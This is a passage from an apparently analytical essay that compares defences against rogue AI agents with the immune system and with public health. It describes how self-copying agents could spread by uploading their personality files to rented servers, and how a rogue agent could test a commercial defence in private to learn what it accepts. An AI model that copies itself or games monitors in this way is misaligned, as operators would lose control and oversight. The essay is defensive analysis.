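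These weak results don't make autoimmune errors in AI less likely. Any detector will attack some harmless agents if their scores overlap with those of rogue agents, and this would be true even if the comparison with immunity were worthless. The comparison is more useful as a source of possible restraints, each of which engineers have to test on computers.

### Immune cells have the body's support

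*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, described how AI agents might spread without copying the large models they run on. In OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, a few text files totalling about 50 kilobytes distinguish each agent from the others. An agent could upload these files to a rented server and start a copy of itself there, which would use a language model over the internet.

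One reader commented that people could easily add an "immune system" of defensive agents that spread in the same way. A respondent objected that the body's systems recognise immune cells and work with them, whereas defensive agents would not automatically get such help. Defensive agents would also have to use resources to protect people, so agents that only copied themselves might outcompete them. Some defenders might mutate and become harmful, though the respondent noted that immune cells can also turn into cancers such as leukaemia.

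Readers also suggested possible remedies. One proposed that trusted organisations sign each defensive agent with a secret key for a limited period, after which the agent would shut itself down. Another suggested that people could create the privileged position themselves by funding the defenders and cutting off hostile agents' money and computing power.

These remedies only work if the parties involved agree on whose signatures to trust. A company can decide that for its own network, so its defensive agents can be in much the same position as immune cells. On the open internet, other defences would probably mistake unfamiliar defensive agents for attackers.

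A further comment pointed out that defenders usually can't read a suspect agent's files, so they have to judge it by behaviour such as renting servers and opening accounts, which legitimate software also does. The commenter compared this to the way immune cells check markers on a cell's surface. But those markers include fragments of proteins made inside the cell, whereas nobody can force a rogue agent on a stranger's server to display samples of its contents. Defenders are therefore likely to make more mistakes outside their own networks.

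### People have claims that cells lack

The body can replace almost any cell, and Somayaji and colleagues made this disposability one of their design principles. Nearly all of a person's cells carry the same genes, which they can pass on only through that person's children. A liver cell killed by mistake therefore loses nothing in evolutionary terms if the body survives and reproduces. Businesses that use the same hosting company don't succeed or fail together in this way.

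Suppose a defence wrongly blocks 100 businesses, costing each one $1,000, and saves 10,000 other customers $20 each. The savings total $200,000 and the losses total $100,000, so a body would benefit from a trade like this. But the blocked businesses lost money so that other people could save, and they can reasonably demand compensation. The savings would cover full compensation and leave $100,000.

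A defender of the comparison could reply that agents are disposable, since an operator can delete one of a thousand identical copies and start another. That is reasonable if the agent has no unique memories or unfinished work, but its user may still have a claim if the deletion delays an important job.

Claims like these should make autoimmune errors less common. A hosting company that has to pay for wrongful suspensions has a reason to demand stronger evidence before it suspends anyone. Claims will probably do less to prevent allergic errors, because when a website turns away an outsider's agent, the outsider often has no contract with the website.

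### AI defences have no evolutionary history

Natural selection has tested immune systems on enormous numbers of animals, and those whose immune systems killed them young left no offspring. A new AI defence has no such history, so autoimmune errors are more likely when it first goes into use. Its developers can partly make up for this by testing it on millions of recorded sessions, and they can correct a fault in hours instead of generations. But the recordings may not include the kinds of work that legitimate agents start doing later.

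Schrom and colleagues argue that engineering resembles evolution more than people think. Engineers, like evolution, mostly modify what already exists, because new software has to work with old software and reusing parts is cheaper. This resemblance is a good reason to compare the two processes, but it isn't a good reason to trust a new defence, because evolution produced working immune systems only after a great many failures.

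The long test also doesn't show that every feature of the immune system is worth copying. Schrom and colleagues describe a theory called constructive neutral evolution, in which more of the possible mutations make proteins depend on each other than make them independent, and the dependence is hard to reverse. A defence can therefore become more complicated without improving. Forrest and colleagues suggest finding out what the parts do by building a system that faces constraints similar to the body's. For example, an engineer could remove the requirement for a second signal and see how many more legitimate agents the defence stops.

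Natural selection favours reproduction over comfort, but an operator can make avoiding harm to users an explicit goal of a defence. Commercial competition may also help. If security products survive by attracting users, as Schrom and colleagues argue, a product that keeps blocking its buyer's own agents should lose sales. Competition should reduce these autoimmune errors more than allergic ones, because a product that blocks strangers' agents may not lose sales.

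### Rogue agents can plan

Garrett discusses the objection that intelligent people plan computer intrusions, whereas bacteria and viruses are "highly-evolved-but-dumb". He suggests that an intelligent attacker could probably make the immune system fail, as doctors do deliberately after a transplant. Stephanie Forrest replied that engineers had so far made only minor changes to natural pathogens, and that pathogens such as Ebola were a worse threat to health than anything people had made.

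Evolution can produce dangerous attackers without intelligence, but planning can still give an attacker an advantage. Suppose a virus needs three changes to disguise itself, each of which occurs by chance in 1 in 10 million copies, and none of them helps without the other two. Only 1 copy in 10²¹ would get all three at once. A rogue agent that understood the defence could make all three changes on its first attempt.

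Self-copying agents could combine planning with evolution. Each agent would try to get around obstacles, and those that spread best would become more common. Changes to their text files would act as mutations, and agents could split and merge more freely than living things do. eggsyntax still considers them less dangerous than a model that copies itself in full, and compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses.

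Schrom and colleagues note that attackers can test many strategies in private and use only the best. A rogue agent with a copy of a commercial defence could learn exactly which behaviour the defence accepts. The operator would then have to treat some of that behaviour as suspicious, and so would also suspect legitimate agents that behave the same way. Private testing therefore makes autoimmune errors more likely even if the rogue agent never tries to provoke them.

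Defensive AI can also plan. A T cell can't investigate why a cell looks unusual, but a defensive AI could check a suspicious agent's work order or call its owner. This would prevent some mistakes if there were time to do it.

### Signatures, logs and backups

Somayaji and colleagues noted that cryptography proves identity with a secret, whereas the immune system judges cells by the protein fragments they display. Engineers can use both methods. Their 1997 proposal kept passwords and access controls, which they compared to the skin and the innate immune system, and added an adaptive layer that monitors behaviour. Signed credentials should reduce mistakes, but only about agents that carry them.

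Logs help operators find and correct the mistakes that remain. Somayaji and colleagues considered whether immune memory counts as an audit trail and concluded that it doesn't provide the kind of accountability computer security needs. A company can record what an agent did and which rule stopped it, and then change the rule, whereas a doctor can't look up why a particular T cell first attacked a patient's pancreas.

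If an AI defence system deletes a legitimate agent by mistake, an operator with a backup can restore it within minutes, although this won't recover a sale missed in the meantime. The body, by contrast, can't replace enough of the beta cells it destroys in type 1 diabetes. The ability to restore agents is probably the best reason to expect autoimmune errors in AI to do less lasting harm than autoimmune disease.

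Backups and logs also need protection from the defence itself. Any cell can become infected, including immune cells, so the body relies on immune cells to guard against infected ones. The 1997 design copied this arrangement, but engineers could instead keep backups, logs and the off switch on separate hardware that neither the defence nor a rogue agent can alter.

### The dispute about the immunological self

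Immunologists and philosophers disagree about whether "self" explains immunity. *The Biological Notion of Self and Non-self*, the philosopher Alfred Tauber's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how immunologists introduced the term after the Second World War as a convenient metaphor. By the late 1970s it had become the foundation of their theories. Tauber questioned its status in his 1994 book, *The Immune Self: Theory or Metaphor?*

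Pradeu and Carosella (2005) argue in *The Self Model and the Conception of Biological Identity in Immunology* that the evidence no longer fits the self model, in which foreign substances trigger an immune response and the body's own normally don't. They had pointed out in an earlier paper that T cells survive selection in the thymus by reacting weakly to the body's own molecules. The body also tolerates many foreign things, such as a fetus and gut bacteria.

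Critics of the self model proposed continuity as a better criterion. On this view, the immune system responds to molecular patterns that differ strongly from those it is used to. Pradeu (2019), in *Philosophy of Biology*, presents a later version, the discontinuity theory, which emphasises sudden change. Devanesan (2024), in *Pregnancy, a test case for immunology*, defends the self model against Pradeu's criticism. The dispute continues, and a 2025 article by Duhamel and Salzet, *Self or nonself*, has the subtitle "end of a dogma?".

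None of this casts doubt on the existence of autoimmune disease. In *On the definition of a criterion of immunogenicity*, Pradeu and Carosella accept that immunologists can keep using the term "self" if they admit that it doesn't adequately explain when immune responses occur. An operator can likewise use "self" for the agents and users it wants to protect, and detect threats by some other rule. The choice of rule affects which legitimate agents the defence harms.

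| Agent | Foreign? | Visible damage? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's usual shopping agent | Yes | No | No |
| A company's own agent restoring files after a disaster | No | No | Yes |
| A company's own agent that gradually starts collecting passwords | No | Not yet | No |

A defence that attacks anything foreign would wrongly stop the shopping agent, and one that attacks sudden changes would wrongly stop the agent restoring files. One that waits for visible damage would stop neither. All three would miss the agent collecting passwords, at least at first.

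### Public health as an alternative

An immune response does not always reduce disease across a whole population, which is the aim of public health. Schrom and colleagues give the example of Covid-19, in which people begin to shed the virus before the immune response causes symptoms. A patient may recover well but have already infected others. Similarly, a company might remove a rogue agent from its own network after the agent has copied itself to a supplier's. A public-health approach would require the company to warn its suppliers as soon as it suspected a problem.

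This approach would also put more effort into prevention. Insecticide-treated bed nets reduce malaria without requiring anybody's immune system to recognise the parasite. For computers, the closest equivalent is to repair the flaws that let rogue agents in. Suppose each hijacked machine leads to R more when every machine is vulnerable. If owners repair a share v of all machines, each hijacked machine leads to only R(1 − v) more, and the outbreak shrinks if

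v > 1 − 1/R

If R is 3, repairing just over two-thirds of the machines is enough. Nobody has to decide which agents are rogue, so nobody suspends a legitimate one by mistake, though a faulty repair can still disable a computer. The formula assumes that rogue agents choose targets at random. If they can search for unrepaired machines, owners will have to repair a larger share.

Owners may not repair enough machines voluntarily. Schrom and colleagues point out that protecting one computer also benefits others on its network, which tempts people to leave the work and expense to someone else. Public-health authorities address the same problem with free vaccines and sometimes legal requirements to vaccinate. Governments could also pay for repairs or require them on machines that many people depend on.

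eggsyntax recommends action by the services that self-copying agents need. Hosting companies could look for servers that constantly call language models, model providers could block suspicious calls, and payment companies could ask for proof of identity. These measures still require someone to distinguish acceptable agents from unacceptable ones, which eggsyntax expects may become very difficult. Public health therefore can't eliminate false alarms.

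Public health offers a better model than the immune system for treating the people affected by containment. Quarantine restricts people who may have been exposed to a disease, even though many of them are healthy. An operator could likewise treat the owner of a suspended agent as someone who may be bearing a burden for others' safety. But public-health measures depend on many organisations working together, so they would probably be too slow against an agent that copies itself every few minutes, and automated containment would still have to come first.

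Governments can also harm their own societies while trying to protect them. The French philosopher Jacques Derrida called this "autoimmunity". One of his examples was Algeria, where in 1992 the authorities cancelled an election that an Islamist party was expected to win, suspending democracy in the name of saving it. His claim is about political choices, which can cause this harm even when nobody mistakes a friend for an enemy, so it can't be used to estimate how often an AI would misidentify legitimate agents. It would apply to a government that monitored everyone's computer use to find rogue AI and destroyed much of the freedom it was trying to defend.
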